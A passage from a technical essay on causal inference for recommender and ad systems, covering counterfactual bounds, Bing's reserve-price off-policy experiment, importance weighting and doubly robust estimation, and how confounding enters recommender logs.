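The usual way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the recommendation deters nobody. This empties the "deterred" row of the table and fixes PN at its lower bound, 29%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) calls this the "no harm" assumption and notes that no trial can measure the quantity it sets to zero. A trial can sometimes refute the assumption, because if the recommendation lowers sales in some group of users, it must deter some of them. But even if sales rise in every group, each group could still contain deterred users, outnumbered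 by persuaded ones.

Monotonicity seems reasonable for many recommendations, though it isn't guaranteed. A user who was about to buy the camera might click on the recommendation, read a bad review and change their mind. If 5% of users are deterred in this way, the trial's results imply that 15% are persuaded, and PN rises from 29% to 43%.

A different assumption gives a very different PN. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) takes a variable's outcomes under different settings of its causes to be independent of each other. In the trial, this would mean that buying when shown the camera gives no information about whether the same user would buy without seeing it. PN would then be 75%, the share of all users who don't buy without the recommendation. Galhotra and Halpern consider the assumption appropriate if the analyst can observe all the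 direct causes of the outcome, and warn that it can fail when one is hidden. A user's bank balance is an obvious hidden cause here, because it affects the purchase with or without the recommendation. Adding a cause to the model also changes PN, which comes to 69% if outcomes are independent only among users with the same interest in photography.

For outcomes on a scale, such as minutes watched, analysts often assume that people keep their rank, so that someone in the top tenth under one policy would also be in the top tenth under another. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, identify conditions of this kind that give every counterfactual question a single answer. Under these conditions, each variable moves in one direction as its background factor increases. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*,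 uses an invented drug trial to show how much the answer depends on such assumptions. Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, which is 2.82 below the average for that dose. The average for a dose of 6 is 9.75. Two different assumptions about how Alice would have scored on that dose fit the trial's results equally well. If people keep their rank, she would have scored 6.93. If the order reverses, so that those who do worst on one dose do best on the other, she would have scored 12.57.

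### Narrowing the range with covariates

More information about each user can narrow the range without assuming anything about who is deterred. Suppose the shop also runs its trial among users who already have the camera in their basket, and 90% of them buy with the recommendation and 80% without it. PN for a buyer in this group is at least 10/90 and at most 20/90, or between 11% and 22%. The range is narrow because most of the group buys even without the recommendation. A covariate helps most when it makes the outcome almost certain.

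Mueller and colleagues give a more dramatic example, with invented records of 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. They ask what share of patients would recover with the drug but not without it. Based on the average effects alone, the share could be anywhere between 0 and 30%. Using the patients' sex as well, and assuming that it is the only confounder, lowers the maximum to about 1%. Only 1 of the 110 women who took the drug recovered, and 114 of the 116 men who did not take it recovered, so hardly any patients could have recovered with the drug but not without it.

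In another of their examples, people have one of two equally common ancestries. If nobody knows which ancestry each person has, a vaccine would make the difference between life and death for 27.5% to 50% of them. The range is 55% to 75% for people with one ancestry and 0 to 25% for people with the other, so anyone who knows their ancestry should use the range for that ancestry instead of the pooled one. Even a "single-case" probability describes everyone with the same recorded information, and it can change a great deal when more information is added.

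### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which combinations of outcomes an experiment can record for the same person. They assume that a person can go through any one causal process only once, which rules out recording both Y(1) and Y(0) for one visit. A recommender's code, however, can run twice on the same input with the same random draws, so replay works for the recommender, though not for its users.

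Experiments can measure some other counterfactuals. A shop can let its policy make a choice, record it, and then toss a coin to decide what the user sees. Some users for whom the policy chose the camera will not see it, and the shop can measure how often they buy it anyway. In the toy shop, that rate is the same 170 in 500 as before, but measuring it this way doesn't require a graph. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this procedure counterfactual randomisation.

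An experiment can also give different versions of an input to different processes. In one example, a college uses one model for admissions and another for financial aid, and both take the same CV as input. The college can change the name on the CV separately for each model to learn how the two decisions about one applicant would combine if the names signaled a different race to each model.

A simulation in the same paper shows that such data can be useful. A social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit and decides each evening whether to log in by phone or computer, while the platform exploits her habits. She succeeds 65% of the time if she follows her inclination and 70% if she ignores it and sticks to the better device. If she picks the device that works best on evenings when she has the same inclination, she succeeds 75% of the time. If she also logs in briefly on a random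 device and takes into account which ads appear, she succeeds 80% of the time.

The probability of necessity depends on both outcomes for the same person. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that data from experiments of this kind cannot determine the exact value of such a quantity unless the analyst also makes assumptions about the form of the equations. The data can still narrow the range of possible values.

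### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that analysts should not try to answer questions about what would have happened in a single case. According to De Lara, Dawid called counterfactual claims that cannot be refuted "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to the effects of interventions.

The camera trial supports this objection, because the shop would sell the same number of cameras under any policy it could base on the trial, whether the recommendation deters nobody or a quarter of users. The difference would matter if the deterred users had some recognisable trait, because the shop could hide the recommendation from them and sell to as many as 60% of its users instead of 35%. But a trial that recorded the trait would reveal the difference, and the question would then be about average effects within groups, which Dawid does not object to.

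Raghavan and Bareinboim reply that experiments can sample some counterfactuals, so it is wrong to dismiss them all as untestable. But their own later theorem implies that the probability of necessity is untestable, as Dawid argues. De Lara concedes that many counterfactual claims are untestable but defends them because concepts such as harm, credit and fairness to an individual depend on them. On this view, analysts choose the assumption that connects a person's two outcomes, and they should state it openly. De Lara's method lets them change this assumption while keeping the graph and the experimental results fixed. For the camera, they would report both 29%, which assumes that nobody is deterred, and 75%, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent, and let readers judge which is more believable.

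The Tian-Pearl bounds don't require such a choice, and sometimes they are enough. Suppose a dispute is about whether a purchase more likely than not depended on the recommendation. If 35% of users bought with the recommendation and 25% without it, PN could be anywhere from 29% to 100%, so the bounds don't settle the dispute. If the rates were 5% and 1%, PN would be at least 80%, even if the recommendation deterred some users.

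## Predicting a changed ad system from its logs

An engineer comparing two policies usually needs only averages and can ignore how one user's two potential outcomes are related. The fullest published example of a causal graph applied to a large commercial system concerns such averages. Bottou and colleagues estimated how Bing's ad engine would have performed with different settings if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change. They used logs of live traffic to which they had added a little randomness.

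### Eight equations for one page

When someone types a query, the engine finds the eligible ads and estimates the probability of a click on each ad in each position. It multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid to get a rank-score, and fills the page to maximize the total rank-score. Each position has a reserve, the minimum rank-score an ad needs to appear there. Ads that miss the reserve for the prominent "mainline" positions may still appear in the sidebar, where users are less likely to notice them.

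Advertisers pay only for clicks, and the price per click is the lowest bid that would have produced the same page. Suppose an ad with a $2 bid and a 10% click estimate (rank-score 0.20) wins the only position over an ad with a rank-score of 0.15. Its advertiser pays $1.50 per click, because a $1.50 bid would have given it a rank-score of $1.50 × 10% = 0.15.

Bottou and colleagues describe all this with eight equations. Each ε is an independent source of randomness.

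| Equation | What it determines | Did the engineers know the function? |
|---|---|---|
| x = f₁(u, ε₁) | query x, from the user's intent u | no |
| a = f₂(x, v, ε₂) | eligible ads a, from the query and the advertisers' inventory v | yes |
| b = f₃(x, v, ε₃) | bids b on those ads | yes |
| q = f₄(x, a, ε₄) | scores q, meaning click estimates and reserves | yes |
| s = f₅(a, q, b, ε₅) | slate s, meaning which ads appear and where | yes |
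| c = f₆(a, q, b, ε₆) | price c of a click on each ad | yes |
| y = f₇(s, u, ε₇) | clicks y, from the slate and the user's intent | no |
| z = f₈(y, c, ε₈) | revenue z, from the clicks and prices | yes |

The engineers knew six of the functions because they had designed them, but they did not know f₁ and f₇, which depend on how users behave.

Replay works only if the analyst knows every function on the causal paths between the change and the outcome. The engineers could rerun an old auction but could not compute how the user would have responded to different ads, so a full replay was impossible.

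### The isolation assumption

The equations describe a single page, but pages affect one another. An irrelevant ad makes a user a little less willing to look at the next one, and advertisers watch their budgets as the end of the month approaches. Bottou and colleagues note that a model of everything the site ever served would have only one data point. To treat the log as repeated trials, they assume that the outcome of one page does not affect the others, so that u and v are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution for each page. They call this the isolation assumption, after isolated systems in thermodynamics.

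The assumption is "only true up to a point", so they recommend monitoring it constantly. Alongside revenue, they measure, for example, how relevant human judges find the ads, and advertiser surplus, which is what the clicks are worth to advertisers minus what they pay. They also prefer clicks per page to revenue per page as a measure of success, since extra clicks usually benefit both sides. These measurements can indicate that a change is reducing goodwill toward the site, but they don't predict how people will react.

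Predictions can depend heavily on this assumption. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, recomputed the payments in logged auctions from the bidding platform iPinYou with higher reserves. They could replay the auctions because payments depend on bids and reserves, not on clicks. With every bid held fixed, the leading rule raised payments by 48% in one season's logs and 44% in the next season's. Real bidders might respond to higher reserves by bidding less or leaving, so Shekhar and Howard use these figures only to choose which rules to test live.

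### Replacing one factor

Under the isolation assumption, the probability of everything that happens on a page, written ω, is a product of nine factors. One is P(u, v), and each equation adds another, which is the probability of the variable it determines given that variable's direct causes. For example, the factor for the scores is P(q | x, a), and the factor for the clicks is P(y | s, u). If K(ω) stands for the product of all the factors except the one for the scores, then

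P(ω) = P(q | x, a) K(ω).

A new scoring model changes P(q | x, a) to some other distribution P\*(q | x, a) and leaves K(ω) alone. The average number of clicks per page under the new model is the sum of y P\*(ω) over everything that could happen on a page. Multiplying and dividing by P(ω) gives

Y\* = Σ y P\*(ω) = Σ y [P\*(ω) / P(ω)] P(ω).

The last expression is an average over pages from the old system, with each page's clicks multiplied by the weight P\*(ω) / P(ω). K(ω) appears in both the top and the bottom of this fraction and cancels. One of its eight factors is P(y | s, u), which contains the user's unknown intent and unknown way of responding to ads. For a log of n pages, this leaves

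Y\* ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = P\*(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ) / P(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ).

The engineers can compute both probabilities in wᵢ because both come from their own software.

Here is a small example. An engine chooses at random between two ads and shows A on 80% of pages and B on 20%. Out of 1,000 pages, the 800 with A get 40 clicks (5%) and the 200 with B get 20 clicks (10%). To estimate what would have happened if the engine had shown each ad half the time, give each page with A a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each page with B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is

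(40 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 7.5%,

compared with 6% in the log.

The random choice matters because the weights cannot remove confounding by anything the engine used to choose the ad but did not log. Bing's logs contain a reversal much like the one in the kidney-stone data. The method also needs overlap, meaning that the engine that produced the logs had some chance of making every choice the new policy might make. An engine that always picks the top-scoring ad provides very little overlap, so engineers have to add randomness.

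### The reserve-price experiment

Bottou and colleagues added it to the mainline reserves. On each page in the experiment, the engine multiplied all these reserves by a random number

m = ρ exp(−σ²/2 + σε),

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. This makes m log-normal with mean ρ. They set ρ to 1 and σ to 0.3, so the reserves stayed the same on average and 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment ran for five weeks and covered 22 million pages.

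They then used the log to estimate what would have happened with other values of ρ. A page's weight is the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For reserves 18% lower (ρ = 0.82), a page with a multiplier of 0.8 has a weight of about 1.2, and a page with a multiplier of 1.5 has a weight of about 0.3.

To check the predictions, they ran a second group of pages over the same weeks with reserves actually lowered by about 18%. Mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page all closely matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the method works on a live system, although it tests only one setting, well inside the range the multipliers covered. The engine also assigned pages to the groups without regard to the user, so users did not get the consistent exposure to lower reserves that might have changed their habits. The check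 therefore tests only the prediction that assumes user behaviour stays fixed.

Compared with a control group without randomness, the randomized pages showed slightly more mainline ads, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. The same log can be used to estimate the effects of many different changes, because only the numerator of the weight differs between them. One such change is raising the reserves for "car insurance" while leaving those for "common cause principle" unchanged.

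### Too little data or too little exploration

Predictions get worse the more the new policy differs from the old one, because the estimate depends increasingly on a few pages with very large weights. If an engine shows B on one page in 1,000 and the new policy would show it on half of all pages, each page with B has a weight of 500. In a log of 10,000 pages, a single click on B then raises the estimate by five percentage points.

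Bottou and colleagues deal with this by clipping, which here means choosing a maximum weight R and setting any weight that reaches it to zero. They usually set R to the fifth largest weight in the data, though they admit that in theory they should choose it before seeing the data. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but also too low, because it throws away some clicks. If the clipped weights average W instead of 1, then 1 − W is the share of the new policy's pages that the log barely covers. If a page can get at most M clicks, the true average lies between the clipped average Ȳ and

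Ȳ + M(1 − W).

For example, suppose the new policy would show A on 45% of pages, B on 45%, and a third ad, C, on the other 10%. The log has no pages with C. The weighted average of the logged clicks is 0.45 × 5% + 0.45 × 10% = 6.75%, and the weights average 0.9. If a page gets at most one click, the true rate could be anywhere from 6.75% to 16.75%. Logging more pages from the same engine would not narrow this range, but occasionally showing C would.

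The paper calls this range the inner confidence interval. An outer confidence interval covers the sampling error in the clipped average, and it shrinks as the log grows. If the outer interval is wide, the engineers should keep collecting the same kind of data, but if the inner one is wide, they should change the experiment to explore more. At Bing, the inner intervals widened sharply once the reserves moved outside the range that the multipliers had covered.

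A common alternative is to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pages. In the example, this gives 6.75/0.9 = 7.5%, a single figure based on the assumption that C would do as well as an even mix of A and B. Bottou and colleagues warn that this kind of estimate is inaccurate when the data cover parts of the range poorly.

The gap between the bounds also matters when an algorithm searches for the best setting. The highest raw estimate may belong to a setting that was tried on few pages and looks good only by luck, so Bottou and colleagues maximise the lower bound instead. With 12 million pages of randomised data, they tuned how much weight the auction gives to its own click estimates this way. Simulating users with a click model would have been risky here, because the setting was meant to compensate for that model's errors.

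### Reweighting on the ads instead of the scores

So far the graph has shown only which factors cancel. It can also make the estimates more precise, because it has no arrow from the scores to the clicks. Users see the ads but not the scores, so two multipliers that lead to the same slate must lead to the same distribution of clicks. Bottou and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of the scores in each weight with the probability of the slate:

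wᵢ = P\*(sᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ) / P(sᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ).

Suppose that, on one page, any multiplier between 0.6 and 1.1 would have produced the same slate. To predict the effect of lowering reserves by 18%, the original method gives this page a weight from 2.2 to 0.6, depending on which multiplier was drawn. The new method divides the probability of the whole range under the new distribution, 68%, by its probability under the old one, 62%, so the weight is always 1.1. A page with no eligible ads looks the same whatever the multiplier, so its weight is exactly 1.

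With weights closer to 1, the inner intervals became much narrower, and the same log gave accurate predictions for a wider range of reserves. The method works if the variables used for the weights block every causal path from the change to the outcome, and if the analyst knows all the functions between the change and those variables. The slate blocks every path from the scores to the clicks, but the scores also affect revenue through prices, so for revenue Bottou and colleagues used both the slate and the prices of the ads that users clicked.

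A similar simplification applies to recommenders that build a slate one item at a time. If users respond only to which items appear, the importance weight should depend on the probability of the set, not on the order in which the model picked the items. Adding up the probability of every order would be slow, since ten items can be picked in 3.6 million orders. Xie and He (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute the set's exact probability by merging partial slates that contain the same items.

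### Adding a prediction of the clicks

The engineers could also combine replay with weighting. They can rerun each auction to find the new slate and use a click model to predict how many clicks it would get. Where the prediction for the slate that users really saw is wrong, the log reveals the error. With ζᵢ as the predicted clicks for the old slate and ζᵢ\* as those for the new one, the estimate is

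Y\* ≈ (1/n) Σ ζᵢ\* + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ζᵢ).

In the two-ad example, a click model might correctly predict a 5% click rate for A but predict 8% for B instead of 10%. It would then predict 6.5% for the half-and-half policy. In the log, the 200 pages with B got 20 clicks, while the model predicted 16. Weighted by 2.5, the four extra clicks add one percentage point, so the estimate is again 7.5%.

Bottou and colleagues note that this is identical to an existing technique called doubly robust evaluation, so named because the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Good predictions also leave smaller errors for the weights to multiply, which mainly narrows the outer interval.

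### How much of the graph was needed

The basic estimator needs very little of it. Bottou and colleagues show that, if prices take separate values, their eight equations reduce to a contextual bandit, a standard model in which a system sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give the usual estimator for this model:

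V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ,

where π₀ is the old policy, π the new one and rᵢ the reward. This is the same calculation as in the two-ad example, under the name inverse propensity scoring. It requires logged propensities and overlap, but no list of what influences the user. Its causal graph has only three variables, with arrows from the context to the action and from both of these to the reward.

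Bottou and colleagues object that this reduction loses the fine structure of the graph. At Bing it was useful because it justified weighting on slates and let the click predictor use the real auction. But most of that structure described software the engineers had written themselves. Their main assumption about users, that people respond to the ads on the page and not to scores they cannot see, is hard to dispute. The study is therefore strong evidence for using a graph of one's own system, but it doesn't show that anyone can draw a reliable graph of what drives users' behaviour.

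The contextual bandit also relies on a version of the isolation assumption. *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (Rohde, 2024) gives two conditions for treating each recommendation in a user's history as a separate round. The user's later responses must not reveal anything new about their interests, and the total value must be a sum of rewards that each belong to one recommendation. Rohde finds this reasonable for clicks but much less so for sales or watch time.

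### Catalogues with thousands of items

An engine that varies one multiplier can explore its whole range in a few weeks, but exploration is harder for a recommender with thousands of films. Rohde imagines a service with 1,000 possible user interests and 1,000 items, which makes a million combinations, and click rates below 1%. Even if it recommended items at random, the service would need an enormous number of log records to find the best item for each interest.

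In experiments by Saito and Joachims, the variance of inverse propensity scoring grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000 and the log stayed the same size. Doubly robust estimates also got worse. Overlap becomes a problem too. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that it is difficult to give every item some chance of appearing without making the service worse for customers.

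Saito and Joachims propose computing weights from an item's attributes, such as a film's genre, instead of from the item itself. In a three-item example, one item never appears in the log and the largest weight among the others is 4, but every category appears and the largest category weight is 1.5. Like Bing's switch from scores to slates, the method relies on a missing arrow, because the item must affect the reward only through its recorded attributes. That assumption is less certain than Bing's, since Bing's engineers knew that users could not see the scores, but nobody knows that two thrillers by the same director are interchangeable. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the assumption unrealistic and offer a doubly robust version that needs weaker assumptions.

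Later methods accept some bias in return for less variance. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025) learns attributes from the data, choosing them to minimise an estimate of the total error. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) tests groupings of items with 7,339 items and only 5,000 logged choices, fewer than one per item. Grouping helped when data were scarce but made little difference when they were plentiful. Deciding how coarse to make the groups was harder, because the bias from grouping depends on differences between items that cannot be measured from so small a log. None of the methods for estimating that bias was reliably better than a rule based only on variance.

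### Systems without usable propensities

Many ad auctions show the ad with the highest score, so every logged ad has a propensity of 1 and every other ad has a propensity of 0. Inverse propensity scoring then counts the clicks on pages where the old and new systems agree and treats all other pages as having no clicks. A new system can therefore never appear better than the old one under this method, as Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Determinism*.

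Their solution, developed at the Korean internet company NAVER, treats the competition as the source of randomness. They estimate how the highest rival score varies between auctions and use this to approximate the propensity for an ad with a given score. In a two-week A/B test of two click models, their method correctly predicted whether the click rate would rise or fall on 13 of 14 days (92.9%), compared with 11 days (78.6%) for a simpler version. The difference is only two days, and the method was no better than the simpler version at predicting the size of the change. Rival scores are also not purely random, so the approximate propensities can reintroduce confounding, for example if competition is stronger on searches where people are ready to buy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead bases its weights on the randomness of users'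 clicks.

At Meta, an ad passes through several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules before anyone sees it, and the logs don't record its overall propensity. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict which policy, old or new, produced a given pairing of user and ad. If the predicted probability of the new policy is three times that of the old one, the pairing gets a weight of 3. They use these weights to train a click model and to correct its predictions, as in doubly robust evaluation.

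They tested the method on a live system and five proposed replacements, whose true click rates they knew from an A/B test. It picked the best replacement in 44% of random subsamples, compared with 24% for weighting alone and 20% for guessing. Its click-rate estimates were off by about 2%, and those from click models without the correction by 12% to 14%. The candidates had very similar click rates, and the estimated order of the top two reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples.

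Malmir and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop relying on logs. They estimate the share of each candidate's ad displays that the old system would almost never have produced, and recommend an A/B test if that share is too large. Like Bing's inner interval, this share does not shrink as the log grows. The rule assumes very large samples, and they have not yet tried it on live traffic. They recommend an A/B test for their own five candidates because the top two are too close to tell apart using the logs.

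## Which confounders bias a recommender's logs

Whether someone clicks on a film depends partly on mood, the weather and many other things that no service records. As in the camera shop example, these do not bias an estimate that adjusts for every input the policy used, because they can affect what the system recommends only through those inputs.

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that unobserved confounding should in principle be impossible in a recommender, because its operator has all the information behind every past recommendation. Most of the paper is about how engineers bring confounding back by ignoring some of that information.

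### When a model can ignore a feature

Suppose a service records two features of each user, x₁ (say, the country) and x₂ (the device). Both affect whether the user clicks. The engineers want a policy that uses only x₁, so for each item a they need the click rate if the system showed a to every user with a given x₁. Back-door adjustment gives

P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ over x₂ of P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁).

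A model trained on x₁ alone estimates the click rate among users who actually saw the item, which is

P(click | a, x₁) = Σ over x₂ of P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | a, x₁).

The two sums differ only in their last factor. If the policy that produced the log did not use the device, x₂, the causal graph has no arrow from x₂ to a. Among users from one country, those who saw the item then have the same mix of devices as everyone else, so the two sums are equal. The engineers can therefore ignore the device, even if it strongly affects clicks. If the policy did use the device, the mixes differ and the estimate has to average over x₂. Merkov and colleagues admit that this is "rather unpalatable to practitioners", because it requires a larger click model and a second model for how x₂ varies with x₁.

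In an invented example, a recommender chooses between two films for users from one country, half of whom watch on a television and half on a phone. Nine times in ten, the old policy showed the better film for the user's device, and otherwise it picked one of the two at random.

| Click rate | Drama | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| On a television | 16% | 18% |
| On a phone | 6% | 2% |
| If everyone saw it | 11% | 10% |
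| In the old policy's log | 6.5% | 17.2% |

A service that has to choose without device data should show the drama. But a model trained without that data would choose the comedy, because 95% of the comedy's appearances in the log were on televisions, where people click on both films more often.

Propensities can also correct this bias. The old policy showed each film with probability 95% on one device and 5% on the other. If the log contains these probabilities, inverse propensity scoring recovers the 11% and the 10%, even if the log doesn't record the device.

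### Dropping a feature from the model

Merkov and colleagues simulate how a team could run into this problem through ordinary engineering. Each of the two features has five possible values, and the simulation uses ten items and 400,000 samples. From Day 1, the policy usually shows the item with the highest predicted click rate and sometimes picks one at random. The engineers train each day's model on the previous day's log.

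| Day | Features the policy uses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, all choices are random | the log has no confounding |
| 1 | x₁ | clicks increase |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | clicks increase again |
| 3 | x₁ | clicks fall below what x₁ alone should give |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ | clicks recover to that level |

After Day 2 the engineers decide that x₂ is not worth the extra complexity and go back to the Day 1 method. The method now fails because the Day 2 policy used x₂ and the new model leaves it out. The training procedure is the same on Days 1, 3, 4 and 5, so checking the code would not reveal the fault. This problem can arise when a model uses fewer features than the old policy did. Using more is safe, so adding x₂ on Day 2 caused no such trouble.

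The bias disappears on Day 4 only because the model trains on a single day's log. A team that trains on the past month's logs would keep the Day 2 rows for a month. The simulation shows how the bias arises, but its click rates are invented, so it doesn't show how much real systems lose. Merkov and colleagues call the problem pervasive based on their knowledge of industry practice, not on a test of live systems.

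### Shared logs and separate models

The bias does not fade with time if a policy that uses x₂ keeps running. In an A/B test, for example, one group of users might get a policy that uses only x₁ while the other group gets one that uses both features. If the engineers train both models on a combined log, the model that uses only x₁ stays biased throughout the test, because part of its data comes from a policy that used x₂. The model that uses both features does not have this bias. In Merkov and colleagues' simulation, training each model only on its own group's log removed the bias but left each model with less data.

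This fault can distort the test's result. In the two-film example, the policy that ignores the device should show the drama and get clicks on 10.95% of visits, allowing for the occasional random pick. When trained on the combined log, it shows the comedy instead and gets clicks on 10.05%. The policy that uses the device gets clicks on 11.85%, so the test would overestimate the value of knowing the device as 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.9.

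Dividing work between teams can have the same effect. A shop that wants sales might look for the item with the highest value of

P(click | item, x) × P(sale | item, x, click),

with one team building the click model and another the sale model. Only visits with a click are of use to the second team. With so little data, the conventional advice is to use fewer features. But the policy multiplies the two predictions, so its choices depend on every feature in either model. Each team then leaves out features that influenced the choice, and those features confound its estimates. The same thing can happen when one model decides whether to show a recommendation at all and another decides which one to show.

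For this second case, Merkov and colleagues recommend training one click model on both decisions and all the features. If the live system can only handle simpler rules, engineers can search for the pair of simple rules that does best according to the full model. The simplification then affects only how the system chooses, so the estimates stay sound.

Whether an advertiser's ad appears depends partly on market conditions that the advertiser may not observe. Merkov and colleagues suggest treating the bid as the action, because the advertiser's own software computed it from recorded inputs.

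### When the log or the model is incomplete

Operators can log everything the policy used, but many do not. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes failures encountered while building a Microsoft service that learns from partly random choices. On the news site MSN, independent processes could update features such as a user's browsing history, so the values later used for training might differ from those the policy had used. Editors also locked some articles in place, for example during breaking news, and typical systems recorded only the editors' choice. An editor who locks a big story is reacting to something that also makes people click, so these rows can be confounded for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The Microsoft service addresses these failures by recording the context, the action and its probability at the moment of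 the decision, and adding the reward when it arrives.

Even a complete log can lead to wrong conclusions if the model does not fit it. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) study a click model, used by many search companies, that adds a score for a result's relevance to a score for its position on the page. Earlier researchers had found that such models got worse as the ranking that produced the logs got better, and some blamed confounding. Hager and colleagues prove that this ranking does not make the model worse if the model can represent the true click probabilities and the data allow only one set of scores.

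They then simulated a million search sessions using queries and documents from Bing. Models that matched the simulated users and used the documents' features recovered the true effect of position, even when the old ranking was as strong as possible and involved no randomness. When the model had fewer features than the old ranking had used, its estimates were wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. This supports Merkov and colleagues' argument. But the same thing happened when the model had every feature and wrongly assumed linear relationships, so recording all the inputs is not enough if the model can't use them correctly.

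Part of the earlier finding was an artefact of simulations that ranked documents by human experts' relevance ratings, which contain information that the documents' features lack. When Hager and colleagues ranked by a trained model's predictions instead, the old ranking mattered much less. They suggest weighting each row by the inverse of its propensity if a company cannot fix its model, perhaps because nobody wrote down the business rules behind past rankings. In their simulations, this made the estimates almost independent of the old ranking, though some error remained. The weighting did not work at all when the old ranking had no randomness.

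### Bing's second ad

Bing's logs contain a reversal that shows how difficult adjustment can be even for an operator with good records. Bottou and colleagues were considering a new click model that would take the strength of the top ad into account when it predicted clicks on the second ad. From three hours of traffic, they drew 2,000 pages on which the engine had given the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click, and 2,000 on which it had given 15% or more. These are the click rates for the second ad:

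| | All pages | Second ad has a low score | Second ad has a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak top ad | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Strong top ad | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, the second ad does better below a strong top ad. But 25% of the pages with a strong top ad also had a high-scoring second ad, compared with about 9% of the other pages. Among both high-scoring and low-scoring second ads, those below a strong top ad do worse.

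Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the user's intention. Someone who wants to buy something types a more commercial query. The engine then gives the top ad a higher score, and the user is also more likely to click on ads in any position. Because the second ad's score also depends on the query, splitting the data by that score removes some of this effect. The remaining difference suggests that a high-scoring top ad takes clicks away from the ad below it.

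They still would not trust the split. The second ad's score is only a rough stand-in for the user's intention. It works if intention affects both scores about equally and nothing else links the top ad's score to clicks on the second ad, but we cannot confirm either condition from the log. An unknown confounder could reverse the conclusion again. The samples are also small: the gap between 6.2% and 7.5% is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the gaps in the other two columns are even smaller relative to their standard errors, so chance alone could have produced all three.

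In the graph of the ad engine, intention affects the scores only through the query, which Bing records. Even so, comparing pages with the same query does not solve the problem, because the engine computes its scores from the query and the eligible ads. For a given query, the top ad's score therefore hardly varies unless the ads do. An operator can record every input and still lack comparable pages on which the system chose differently. Randomising the reserves, as Bottou and colleagues did in their later experiment, creates such pages.

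Bing would also need more than a reliable answer about the top ad to decide whether to adopt the new click model. If strong top ads do take clicks away from second ads, the new model would give second ads lower scores on commercial pages. More of them would then fall below the reserve and move to the sidebar, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money even though the new model was more accurate.

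### When users find items themselves

The argument that confounding must pass through the policy applies only to items the system chose to show. Users also search, browse the catalogue and follow links, and then their own unrecorded reasons determine what they see. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) treats this self-selection as a separate problem from confounding. Both can leave data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. For example, people who dislike horror films rarely watch them, so the horror ratings in a log come mostly from fans.

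In research on ratings, the treatment is often the user's decision to respond. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, point out that hidden influences on this decision may be correlated with hidden influences on the rating. An operator could look up the probability that its own policy would make a given choice, but analysts have to estimate the probability that a user would choose to rate a film.

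A service can limit the problem by recording how each event came about. Yambda-5B, a large public dataset of music listening, labels whether the recommender played a track or the user looked for it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) uses this label to count only the recommended tracks as the policy's actions. It keeps the other tracks in the user's history to help predict what the user will like next.

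### Public datasets without propensities

Researchers outside the companies often have neither the policy's inputs nor its propensities. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, examined four datasets commonly used to compare recommendation models: MovieLens, Netflix, Yahoo! music ratings and a set of coat ratings. An unknown system had influenced which items people rated in each dataset. According to Jadidinejad and colleagues, no public dataset at the time had enough information to show whether a rating followed a recommendation, a visit to the catalogue or a sponsored link.

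Jadidinejad and colleagues found another reversal in MovieLens. On 200,018 test ratings, one model scored 0.373 and another 0.369 on a measure of how highly each ranked the films people liked. The researchers then split the ratings by how strongly the unknown system seemed to have promoted each film. In the group containing 99% of the ratings, the second model led by 0.350 to 0.339. The first model's overall lead came from the other 1%, on heavily promoted films, where it led by 0.695 to 0.418.

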